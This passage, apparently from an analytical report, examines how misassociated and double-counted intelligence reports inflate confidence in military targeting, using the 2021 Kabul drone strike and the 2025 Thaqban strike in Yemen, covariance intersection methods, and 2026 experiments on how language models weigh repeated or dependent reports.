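As more reports arrive, f^n becomes tiny compared with a^n, and the ratio approaches 1/m without ever exceeding it. If m is 0.2, the ratio stays below 5. In a district where 1 building in 20 is military, the odds that the warehouse is military therefore stay below 5 to 19, and the probability stays below 21 per cent, however many reports arrive.

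| Number of reports | Probability military if the link is certain | If m = 0.05 | If m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 20.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 40.8% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 49.2% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 51.2% | 20.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 51.3% | 20.8% |

An analyst who ignored the chance that the reports concern a military neighbour would be almost certain after five reports, when the correct probability would be about one in five. In this district, the correct probability would reach 90 per cent only if that chance were below 0.6 per cent.

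The limit exists because all the reports depend on the same link. If an analyst had linked each report separately, with an independent 20 per cent chance of error each time, each would still have a likelihood ratio of 3, and five together would raise the probability to 93 per cent. In practice, reports often share a link. Once a file connects a phone number to a building, for example, every later call from that phone goes into the same file.

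Evidence about the link can raise the limit, but more reports of the same kind cannot. Suppose one photograph shows a painted sign that only one of the three warehouses has, and this reduces m from 0.2 to 0.02. The limit on the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 50, and the highest possible probability from 21 to 72 per cent. Such evidence matters most where military and civilian buildings stand close together, as with the school beside a naval base in Minab, though the reported fault there was an outdated record.

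### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at the airport. The Americans expected another attack, and the strike targeted a white Toyota Corolla that they believed was carrying explosives. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

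General Frank McKenzie described the events that led to the strike in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before it, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of it conflicting. One recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a particular compound, so the strike cell, the team responsible for finding and attacking the threat, watched it with up to six drones. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there. The drones followed it for eight hours, until a missile hit it at 4:53 p.m. in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport.

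The description did little to identify a particular car. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and often appear in threat reports. Ahmadi's car stood out because it stopped at the compound.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kabul had 10,000 white Corollas, one of which belonged to the attackers. Their car had a 50 per cent chance of stopping at the compound that morning, and each of the others had a 1 in 2,000 chance. The expected number of cars stopping there would be about 5 for the other Corollas and 0.5 for the attackers', so a Corolla that stopped would have about a 9 per cent chance (0.5 out of 5.5) of being the right one. The stop would be an excellent reason to watch the car, but very weak grounds for destroying it.

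During the day, the strike cell interpreted ordinary events as signs of an attack. The table combines McKenzie's account with later explanations from officials and journalists.

| What happened | How the strike cell interpreted it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A man at the first compound handed over a bag | The airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag |
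| Men loaded containers into the car | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was unreliable |
| A man approached the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A large fireball followed the missile | Explosives in the car | A propane tank behind the car |

Most of these observations were correctly attached to Ahmadi's car, but they had likelihood ratios close to 1 because innocent people in Kabul also carry laptop bags and water. The intelligence about an attack may have been much stronger, but it concerned somebody else. At about the time the men were unloading bags and jugs at the aid organisation's office, American forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. McKenzie's account implies that the strike cell connected this with the Corolla. If so, it used a report about one person as evidence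 against another because the times matched.

Eight hours of video did not correct the original mistaken link. As far as is known, the drones never switched by mistake from Ahmadi's car to another during the day, but his was the wrong car. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later said that the military "never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla", according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*. The correct answer was therefore that none of the candidates was the right object, a possibility that probabilistic data association includes and nearest neighbour leaves out when there is a candidate in the gate. McKenzie said the cell had followed other people that day but lacked the resources to watch anyone else as closely.

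The compound may also have been wrongly linked to ISIS-K. McKenzie said ISIS-K had definitely used it and that rockets were launched from there the next day. Just Security, citing later reporting by *The New York Times*, writes that the military still did not know where the ISIS building was. If the compound was the wrong one, the car's visit there was not evidence of a link to ISIS-K.

### The inspector general's findings and the critics' reply

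Said's investigators interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved in the strike. The public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), says the car and its driver posed no risk but that those involved believed they were stopping an attack. It finds no violation of law, including the law of war, and attributes the mistaken strike to "execution errors" together with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes.

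Said, the official who had examined the classified evidence, considered the initial link between the Corolla and the threat "reasonable" because the intelligence connected the car to particular places. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he described a misassociation, saying that the breakdown was in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" and car, and probably not in the intelligence itself.

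He recommended measures against confirmation bias, including a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. He also called for better information sharing and better checks for civilians. In footage from two minutes before the launch, his investigators saw a child whom nobody had noticed at the time.

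Critics thought this was too lenient on the military. Just Security questioned how a common car, a bag and some containers could have seemed to confirm a plot, and why the military did not already have a red team for this purpose. It also objected that after 20 years in Kabul the strike cell did not recognise the office of an American aid organisation when the car stopped there. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that investigators had made similar recommendations many times before and that the underlying intelligence failures remained unaddressed.

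Said's defence is partly that the cell had little time. Analysts can spend days or more establishing a target's pattern of life before an ordinary counterterrorism strike, as Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* explains. This cell had hours and believed an attack was close, which makes the mistake easier to understand. But the most useful missing information was who owned the car and whose office it had visited, and another day of drone video might not have revealed either. Said may well be right that the initial link was a reasonable lead. The critics' better point is that the cell never seems to have tested that link separately from the suspicious behaviour it was seeing.

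On the public evidence, the misidentification of Ahmadi was a human error, and the published accounts do not indicate that an AI system flagged the car. McKenzie said "We selected this car based on its movement" at a known location of interest, and both he and Said described people interpreting intelligence and video. McKenzie also said the threat reports came mostly from intercepted signals, with some from human sources, and did not mention open-source evidence. Software may still have played a supporting part that remains secret, because Said's full report is classified and JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* describes the 66 pages released from Central Command's separate investigation as partly redacted.

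## Reports that share a source counted as independent

An analyst who attaches every report to the right building can still err by counting copies of one report as independent. In the warehouse example, the odds that the building is military start at 1 to 19, and each independent report of armed men multiplies them by 6. Four such reports multiply the odds by 1,296 and raise the probability from 5 per cent to 98.6 per cent. But if three of the four reports copied the fourth, the analyst has only one independent report, and the probability should be 24 per cent.

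Double counting means treating reports that share a source or an error as independent confirmation, whether by an officer, a formula or a language model. Bayes' rule avoids it if the likelihood ratio for each new report takes account of the earlier ones. For a second report, the analyst needs to know how often it would appear for military buildings and how often for civilian ones, among buildings that already have the first report. Someone who reposts everything will repost true and false claims equally often, so their repost has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the building is military.

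### How reports come to depend on each other

Verbatim copies are the easiest to find, because software can compare the text of two posts or the hashes of two files. It will still miss some screenshots and cropped photographs.

Other reports draw on one original without simply copying it. A newspaper may quote the post, or an analyst may read it and then look at a satellite image of the warehouse. Her report contains some new evidence, but the post has influenced how she reads the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would normally judge 60 per cent of military buildings and 10 per cent of civilian ones to be military. Once she has read a post saying that armed men are there, those figures rise to 70 and 40 per cent. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 (70 divided by 40) instead of 6. Together, the post and her report raise the probability that the warehouse is military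 to 36 per cent, but an officer who treated them as independent would use the ratio of 6 and arrive at 65 per cent.

Two analysts can also make the same mistake when neither has read the other's work. Both may take a quarry for the entrance to an underground base, because from above each can have cut rock faces, access roads and heavy trucks. In robotics, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists shared noise and reuse of the same map among the reasons why measurements that look separate can have related errors. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, writes that the assumption of independent errors "fails routinely" when several machines observe the same world.

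Testing analysts on buildings of known function can reveal a shared blind spot that checking who copied whom cannot. Suppose two analysts examine the same 1,000 civilian buildings and each wrongly calls 100 of them military. Suppose also that the second analyst correctly recognises 60 per cent of military buildings, whether or not the first does. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 10 mistakes. If they share 60, the second analyst agrees with the first 60 per cent of the time when the first wrongly calls a building military, and just as often when the first is right, so the agreement adds no evidence. If they shared more than 60 mistakes, their agreement would be slightly weaker evidence than the first analyst's opinion alone.

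A system's own output can also come back to it as new evidence. Suppose the software gives the warehouse a 24 per cent chance of being military and lists it as a possible site. An officer copies the entry into a daily summary, and the next day the software counts the summary as a new report with a ratio of 6. The probability rises to 65 per cent. Two more rounds raise it to 92 and then 98.6 per cent, although nobody has looked at the warehouse again. The loop is easy to miss because each summary has a new date and a human author. Engineers sometimes call it "data incest", though Ajgl and Straka write that they know of no proper definition (*Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, 2024).

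### The effective number of sources

Sources are often only partly dependent. Suppose six analysts estimate the position of a parked truck from satellite images and average their answers. Their mistakes in reading the images differ and tend to cancel out. But if all six use the same map, and it is slightly misaligned with the ground, averaging does not remove that error.

The correlation, ρ, measures how closely two analysts' errors agree, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance, σ², is the average squared error. If k analysts all have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is:

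σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent analysts would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With six analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.7. Their average has a typical error of 7.6 metres, compared with 4.1 if their errors were unrelated. Adding more analysts of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, and even 100 of them would be equivalent to only 1.98 independent analysts. Adding one analyst who used a different map, and whose errors were unrelated to the others', would raise the effective number from 1.7 to 2.7.

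The formula works less well for reports that only assert or deny something. In the warehouse example, suppose there is some chance, c, that all four accounts copy one post, and that otherwise they report independently, at the earlier rates of 60 and 10 per cent. The combined likelihood ratio for four reports is:

[c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.6⁴] / [c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 0.1⁴]

| Chance, before any reports arrive, that the four accounts copy one post | Probability that the warehouse is military after four reports |
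|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% |
| 1% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 48.0% |
| 50% | 27.7% |
| 100% | 24.0% |

A small chance of copying matters this much because four unrelated false alarms at the same civilian building are very rare, about 1 in 10,000. One false post copied by three other accounts is much more likely. An analyst would therefore need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the accounts were not copying before treating four matching reports as anything close to proof.

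In this calculation, c is also the correlation between any two of the reports. With a correlation of 0.5, four reports have an effective number of 1.6. Treating them as 1.6 independent reports would give a probability of about 48 per cent, well above the correct 28 per cent. The effective number can show how little evidence related reports may provide, but an analyst shouldn't put it directly into Bayes' rule.

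### Fusing estimates when the correlation is unknown

Fusion software often combines numerical estimates, such as a vehicle's position. If two estimates have variances P₁ and P₂ and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the best combination is P, where:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

When software fuses two estimates that each have a variance of 1 and treats them as independent, it calculates a fused variance of 0.5. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the fused estimate is unchanged and its true variance is still 1, but the software calculates 0.5. Repeated exchanges make this worse. If two stations start with the same estimate and keep sending each other their fused results, the calculated variance halves with each exchange. After three exchanges, an estimate with a typical error of 10 metres appears to have a typical error of 3.5 metres.

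Software could correct for the overlap if the correlation between the errors were known. But *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) explains that this correlation cannot be calculated in a network where each station has only its own data. Assuming a plausible value is not safe either. An assumed correlation of 0.5 gives a fused variance of 0.75 in the example, which is still too low if one estimate is a copy of the other.

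Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann developed, is a rule for fusing estimates safely when nobody knows how far their errors are related. For estimates x₁ and x₂, the fused variance P and the fused estimate x are:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P[ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂]

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses it to make P as small as possible. Because the two weights add up to 1, the rule takes a weighted average of the estimates' confidence, whereas ordinary fusion adds it up. If both variances are 1, the first line becomes 1/P = ω + (1 − ω) = 1, so the fused variance is 1 whatever the weight, which is correct for two copies of the same estimate.

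Covariance intersection never states a variance smaller than the true one, however the errors are correlated, provided that the variances supplied for the original estimates were not too small. Cros and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best possible guarantee for two estimates when nothing is known about how their errors are related. The method does not correct overconfidence in the original estimates, so someone who very confidently mistakes a quarry for a base will still be too confident after using it, though no more so than before.

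For a single quantity, covariance intersection keeps the smaller of the two variances. It is more useful when the estimates are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor locates a building with a typical error of 10 metres east to west and 20 metres north to south, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a typical error of 12.6 metres in both directions. Treating the sensors as independent would give 8.9 metres. If each estimate's uncertainty is drawn as an ellipse, the fused ellipse must contain the intersection of the two, which gives the method its name.

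Covariance intersection overstates uncertainty when the sources really are independent. Two independent estimates, each with a variance of 1, have a true fused variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection still gives 1. With ten estimates, the true variance is 0.1 and the method still gives 1, so a position accurate to about 3 metres appears accurate only to 10. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats this loss of precision as modest, while Cros and colleagues say the rule's assumptions are often too cautious for practical use. The loss is small for two sensors but grows with each independent source. In targeting, it could lead a commander to ignore a real threat, or to underrate several independent reports that a building is a school.

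A similar rule for yes-or-no reports would raise each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. Four ratios of 6 would then give a combined ratio of 6 and a probability of 24 per cent, which is right for four copies of one report but far too low for four independent reports. This rule can still overstate the evidence, because two analysts who share enough false alarms can together provide weaker evidence than one of them alone.

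### Recovering the lost information

*Split covariance intersection* recovers some of the loss by dividing each estimate's variance into two parts. One part, D, may be related to the errors in other estimates, and the other, I, is known to be independent. For two estimates of one quantity:

1/P = ω/(D₁ + ωI₁) + (1 − ω)/[D₂ + (1 − ω)I₂]

If two estimates each have a variance of 1, and half of that variance is independent, fusing them with equal weights gives a variance of 0.75. The fused variance would be 0.5 if all of the estimates' variance were independent, as in ordinary fusion, and 1 if none were. For six estimates, each with half its variance independent, the rule gives 0.58, the same as about 1.7 independent sources.

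This method requires knowing how large the independent part is. In a satellite image, camera noise might be independent and map alignment error shared, and engineers can measure both. It is much harder to tell what fraction of an anonymous post is independent of another post. Underestimating the shared part also brings the overconfidence back. If 80 per cent of the variance is shared but the software has recorded 50 per cent, it will calculate a variance of 0.75 when the true one could be 0.9. Cros and colleagues extend the method to use known correlations between errors, such as those caused by a disturbance that affects every estimate, but that requires even more information.

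Ajgl and Straka studied two estimates that contain a common error of unknown size. They found that knowing only that the error exists did not reduce the best guaranteed variance below that of plain covariance intersection. A related rule, inverse covariance intersection, can do better when the estimates share information. But Ajgl and Straka warn that its guarantee fails if someone reuses the estimates, as happens when a system's output returns as evidence. It also fails if the stated variances are upper limits instead of exact values.

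Software can use provenance, the record of where a piece of evidence came from and what it was derived from, to count the original sources. Suppose the four reports about the warehouse are a post, a repost, a news article quoting the post, and a satellite reading by someone who had seen none of them. The first three have one origin, so there are two independent reports, and the probability is 65 per cent. Treating all four as completely dependent would give 24 per cent, and treating them as completely independent would give 98.6 per cent.

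Tracing reports to a shared source works only if every item has a record of what it was based on. A platform may record a repost, but there may be no record if someone rewrites a claim they read in a private chat, or if the author of the original deletes it. Provenance records also cannot reveal a blind spot shared by people who never exchanged anything. Finding one still requires comparing their mistakes on cases where the truth is known.

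*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that, where possible, machines send each other what is new in their latest measurement instead of their full updated estimate. An intelligence officer could likewise report "armed men at the gate at noon on Tuesday" with its source, and leave out the judgement that the warehouse is probably military. This would prevent some double counting, because the recipient could weigh the observation without counting the earlier evidence again.

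### The posts about Thaqban

In the spring of 2025 the United States was bombing the Houthis, the armed movement that holds Yemen's capital, Sanaa. On 1 April an anti-Houthi X account claimed to have found a Houthi missile launcher in Thaqban, on the outskirts of the city. The account's profile suggested its owner lived in Houston. Drop Site News' *Pentagon May Have Drawn on Anonymous Social Media Accounts* gives the fullest account of what followed.

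A better-known account, VleckieHond, then posted a thread saying that a quarry at the same coordinates was an underground Houthi base. The anonymous analyst who ran the account had examined satellite images but had also relied on the launcher claim for part of her evidence. She later said she had privately marked the site as only "possible". The thread left this out, so readers could not distinguish this identification from ones she was sure of.

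Although the second post drew on the first, a reader who came across both would have found two accounts on two continents, apparently using different methods, agreeing about one place. The satellite images were additional evidence, but the analyst already had the claim of a launcher in mind when looking at them.

An airstrike hit homes in Thaqban in late April. Airwars (2025), a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, puts the strike at about 8 p.m. on 27 April and identifies four damaged homes. Drop Site News dates it to 28 April. Airwars' date is probably more accurate, since Airwars gives an hour, quotes residents and last revised its entry in June, while Drop Site News published within days of the strike.

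Al-Masirah, the Houthis' television channel, reported the first toll, eight dead, and Drop Site News gave the same figure. Yemen's health ministry in Sanaa reported 12. Airwars counts at least 11 civilians killed, including eight children and two women, and four injured. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an earlier copy of the same entry, gives 11 to 13 killed and grades the evidence "Fair". That grade means at least two credible sources reported the harm and an armed force was probably active nearby.

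Not all of the 42 sources Airwars lists are independent. At least 13 of the 41 images and videos came from al-Masirah. The count of 11 deaths rests on stronger evidence than the number of sources, because it comes from lists of the dead in three families, along with posts by relatives and neighbours and notices of separate funerals. The Guardian's *‘Nothing left to bomb’* (2025) also reports at least 11 deaths, but it used Airwars as a source, and Airwars' entry quotes the Guardian. Each names the other, so a careful reader can avoid counting them twice.

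After news of the deaths, the analyst apologised on X. She called the identification "a very severe mistake", said her reading of the images had been incomplete and she should never have posted it, and published proof of a €500 donation to charity. She also said she was fairly certain that US Central Command, which runs American operations in Yemen, did not take targets from Twitter. The posts making claims about Thaqban have since disappeared, which makes it harder to check what they said. Airwars, for instance, cites a post's claim that the Houston account had placed the launcher inside a home.

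### Whether the strike relied on the posts

No public evidence shows that it did. In 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts*, a defence official said the military does not use information from open-source social media accounts to select targets. The official said Central Command relies on detailed and comprehensive intelligence, but declined to say whether the United States had carried out the strike. Every source in Airwars' entry that named an attacker blamed the United States.

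The suspicion rests mainly on the order of events and the analyst's reputation. Knights had cited her work and called her an "ever-resourceful analyst" in *Assessing the Houthi War Effort Since October 2023* (2024), an article in a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point. According to Drop Site News, the article's statement about hundreds of buried weapons storage containers was based on her analysis alone. Knights continued to praise her professionalism after the apology.

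The citation makes it likely that some people in or near the military knew the account. It appeared a year before the quarry post, so it doesn't show whether anyone at Central Command read or believed that post. But it illustrates how an account can acquire authority: an officer who had seen the journal might give her next identification a high grade for its source, even when she herself considered it only possible.

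The contracts for Maven show that open-source material can enter American targeting software. The official's denial concerned the selection of targets and did not address whether a post could have added weight to a site that analysts were already considering. But the possibility that posts could enter the software is weak evidence that a particular post did. Several news articles repeating the suspicion do not strengthen it, because they all start from the same sequence of posts and strike.

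Other explanations also fit that sequence. American analysts may have misread the same quarry in the same way themselves, without relying on the post. They may also have had unrelated intelligence about the houses or someone in them. One account claimed that ten Houthis died in Thaqban, while a neighbour at the funeral told the Guardian that there was no sign of a military target. Outsiders can't establish that this was a false identification without knowing what the attackers were aiming at, although the analyst's retraction and the deaths of whole families make it plausible.

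A later Pentagon review leaves the matter open. Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (2026) reports that the review acknowledged civilian deaths in three April 2025 strikes, in or near Sanaa and at the port of Ras Isa, but the article does not mention Thaqban. Central Command used open-source reporting, along with its own intelligence and imagery, to reach those findings, but it was assessing harm after the strikes rather than choosing targets.

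Drop Site News concedes that the match between the posts and the strike may be a coincidence. How surprising that would be depends on how many sites the two accounts had named and how many of those the United States later bombed. By Central Command's count, the campaign had hit more than 800 targets by the end of April. Analysts who publish large numbers of suspected Houthi sites would expect some of them to be among those targets, even if nobody in the military read the posts.

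## How language models weigh repeated and related reports

When a language model summarises forty reports about the warehouse, its answer depends partly on how many separate observations it counts. The model might miss that two reports share a source. It might also identify the shared source but still count the reports as separate confirmations, or discount them by the wrong amount. Several experiments from the autumn of 2026 help distinguish these errors.

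### An experiment with an exact answer

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) invented a problem for which they could calculate exactly how much evidence each related report adds.

Each puzzle, or "world", has a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. The prompt gives the probability of a 1 before any evidence, which is 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Two sources each form a reading of the state and express it in three reports, but random errors may reverse some of the reports. Any single report is right 65 per cent of the time.

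Dependence here means the correlation between whether two reports from one source are right. It is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, depending on the world. At 0, the three reports share a source label but their errors are unrelated, as if three analysts in one office had each studied a different photograph. At 1, they always match, like reposts. At 0.3, a source's reading is right about 75 per cent of the time, and each report has a 20 per cent chance of reversing it.

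To find the exact probability, Shao and colleagues calculated how likely the six reports would be if the state were 1 and if it were 0, allowing for both possible readings by each source. They then applied Bayes' rule. The table shows the calculation for a starting probability of 50 per cent and six reports of 1.

| Dependence | Independent reports that three matching reports are worth | Correct probability that the state is 1 | Probability if each source counts once |
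|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Four models answered questions about 2,976 worlds, 744 at each level of dependence. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. The prompt described how the reports arose and gave every number needed to calculate the answer.

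Shao and colleagues gave the models each world twice, once as a plain list of reports and once with an added rule that, for each source, the models should "use only its earliest original report and count it once". They scored each answer by its mismatch, the squared difference between the model's probability and the exact one. A mismatch of 0.04 corresponds to a typical error of 20 percentage points.

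### Why the counting rule made two strong models worse

Without the rule, all but 3 of Opus and Sol's 5,952 answers were within 0.001 of the exact probability. When given the rule, they followed it in every world. In worlds where the reports were independent, this raised their mismatch by 0.044 from almost zero, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

The models applied the rule correctly, but the rule required them to discard four of the six reports. When the errors are unrelated, each discarded report is as informative as each one kept. Shao and colleagues could calculate the resulting error before running any model, because following the rule exactly gives a mismatch of 0.044 in these worlds.

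| Model | Answers that matched the rule, independent reports | Change in mismatch, independent reports | Change in mismatch, fully dependent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | +0.044 (worse) | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | +0.044 (worse) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | +0.030 (worse) | −0.030 (better) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | −0.014 (better) | −0.003 (could be chance) |

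The rule is meant for models like Haiku, which without it counted three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones, although they were worth only one. In the warehouse example, overcounting three copies of one post on that scale would raise the probability from 24 per cent to 91 per cent. The rule almost eliminated this error, reducing Haiku's mismatch from 0.031 to 0.001. But when the reports were independent, Haiku followed the rule almost as closely, and its mismatch rose from 0.014 to 0.043.

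Luna's most common answer was the starting probability, as if there were no reports. Giving it the rule led it to use the evidence more, and its estimates improved even though it rarely applied the rule correctly. It gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 worlds with independent reports where that answer differed from the starting probability.

Following a counting rule therefore does not necessarily make a model's estimates more accurate. Opus and Sol ranked first for following the rule and Luna ranked last, but ranking the models by change in accuracy reverses that order.

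Counting the majority view of each source once would have done less harm than counting its earliest report, which may be the odd one out when the source's three reports disagree. When reports are independent, the majority rule has a mismatch of 0.019, less than half that of the earliest-report rule Shao and colleagues tested. They calculated this figure but did not try the majority rule on the models.

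They tried a note saying that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note rarely made the four models worse, but when reports were fully dependent, it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did. Listing the reports under source headings changed the average mismatch by less than 0.002.

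### Copies of one news story

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their software linked 18.9 per cent of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the linked pairs they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

They then showed language models reports from invented outlets and asked whether a claim was true. The table covers 80 false claims about invented people, so no model could check them against what it learned in training. All four models are older than those in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

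| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
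| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table tracing them to one wire story | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

A model that handled reprints correctly would accept a claim about as often after three copies as after one. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted claims far more often after three copies. The number of outlets made the difference for Llama 3.2, which accepted no claims when all three copies came from a single outlet. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so more copies could have little effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64 to 76 per cent, which could be chance. The two smaller models accepted claims less often after ten copies than after three, and Metales and colleagues found no full explanation for this.

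The note about the shared source had no clear effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected for it. If the note had only made Pro count three copies as one report, Pro should have accepted about 64 per cent of the claims. It accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim about invented people when the same note was attached. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. In targeting, a system that did the same could dismiss a correct report that a building is a school because the report came with a note about its origin.

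Another approach is to remove copies before the model reads the reports. In a simulated stream of news, showing models only one report from each detected group of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of truths they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. This approach depends on detecting the copies, and text matching found 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a method for removing duplicate reports that responded strongly to how the reports were written and hardly at all to where their evidence came from.

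Metales and colleagues had more success by comparing names, dates and figures, since a reworded copy keeps most of them. This test caught between 81 and 91 per cent of the machine rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. It caught 11 of 63 articles in which journalists had drawn on the same source, because journalists tend to add details. Military reports are probably more like the journalists' articles than the machine rewrites, since an officer who passes on a post may well add local knowledge.

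### Several papers from one medical trial

A similar problem arises in medical research even when no text is copied. One clinical trial can produce a main paper and several later analyses, so a reader who counts papers will overestimate the number of trials. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this mistake.

One of Krishna and colleagues' cases concerns erenumab, a migraine drug. In one task, the model read the main paper from a trial called STRIVE, then saw a later analysis of STRIVE and a paper from a separate trial, ARISE, and had to choose which of those two was independent of the main paper. In another task, run in a fresh session, it saw the main STRIVE paper and the later analysis and had to assess the combined evidence. The researchers checked whether it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration.

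OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the independent trial in all 10 attempts on each of three medical topics. But in the assessment task, it marked a trial's second paper as independent corroboration of the first in all 5 attempts on each topic. It made this error only with papers that looked new, never with exact repeats.

On two other topics, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in 4 out of 5 attempts. When Krishna and colleagues gave it trial identifiers and told it to combine the evidence by trial, it stopped making the mistake and still credited the trials that were independent. The same change did not help two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, which made the mistake every time.

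These results come from repeated attempts at a handful of topics, so they show that the error can be very consistent but not how common it is. They also don't measure how overconfident the model became. A model might mislabel a later analysis of the same trial and still raise its confidence by a reasonable amount, because the later analysis can contain useful findings.

### Which facts about the evidence change the answer

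Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models for the same gap between recognition and use. In their 500 fictional scenarios, two sources disagree. One has been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. They asked each model which source had the better record, then swapped the records to see whether the model's choice between the two accounts changed.

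In the main set of 300 scenarios, Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5 per cent of the time, but swapping the records never changed its choices overall. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both named the better source every time, but the swap reversed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time and changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 6 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested shared sources by comparing two speakers who passed on one original record with two speakers who each had a separate record. Separate records changed GPT-5.4's answers by 75 points, GPT-6 Sol's by 42 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 27. Repeating a single report changed GPT-5.4's answers by only 3 points but Claude Opus 4.7's by 17, although the repetition added no information.

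These models can respond to the independence of sources, but a model's sensitivity to it in one prompt layout is a poor guide to its sensitivity in another. In another set of prompts, which also varied the sources' records and the clarity of the evidence, the effect of independence on GPT-6 Sol fell to 0.7 points. A larger effect isn't necessarily better, because the scenarios have no single correct answer.

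Changing the prompt helped some models use what they had recognised. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping the sources' records from 1 to 26 points in one and from 5 to 14 in the other. Organising the facts by source and adding a general principle for weighing them raised it to about 65 points in both. In a smaller Qwen model, the effect never exceeded 1 point with any prompt.

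How software divides evidence into records can also change its weight. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words in different arrangements. When they split one source's text into four records, the probability the models gave to the answer that text supported rose by 10 to 33 percentage points. When they merged text from four sources into one record, the probability of the answer those sources supported fell by 9 to 32 points. A fusion system that cuts a long intelligence report into passages might therefore give it extra weight even if no one has copied it.

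Agreement among several agents reading the same feed can also look like confirmation. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that acceptance of unsupported claims stayed above 50 per cent after a majority vote or a review by another model.

### Recognition, use and the size of the correction

The stronger models usually recognise that reports share a source when the prompt makes this clear. They are more likely to fail when a reworded report arrives with no record of its origin. Liu and colleagues prove that no method relying on the text alone can always recover which reports share a source if two different histories could have produced exactly the same text.

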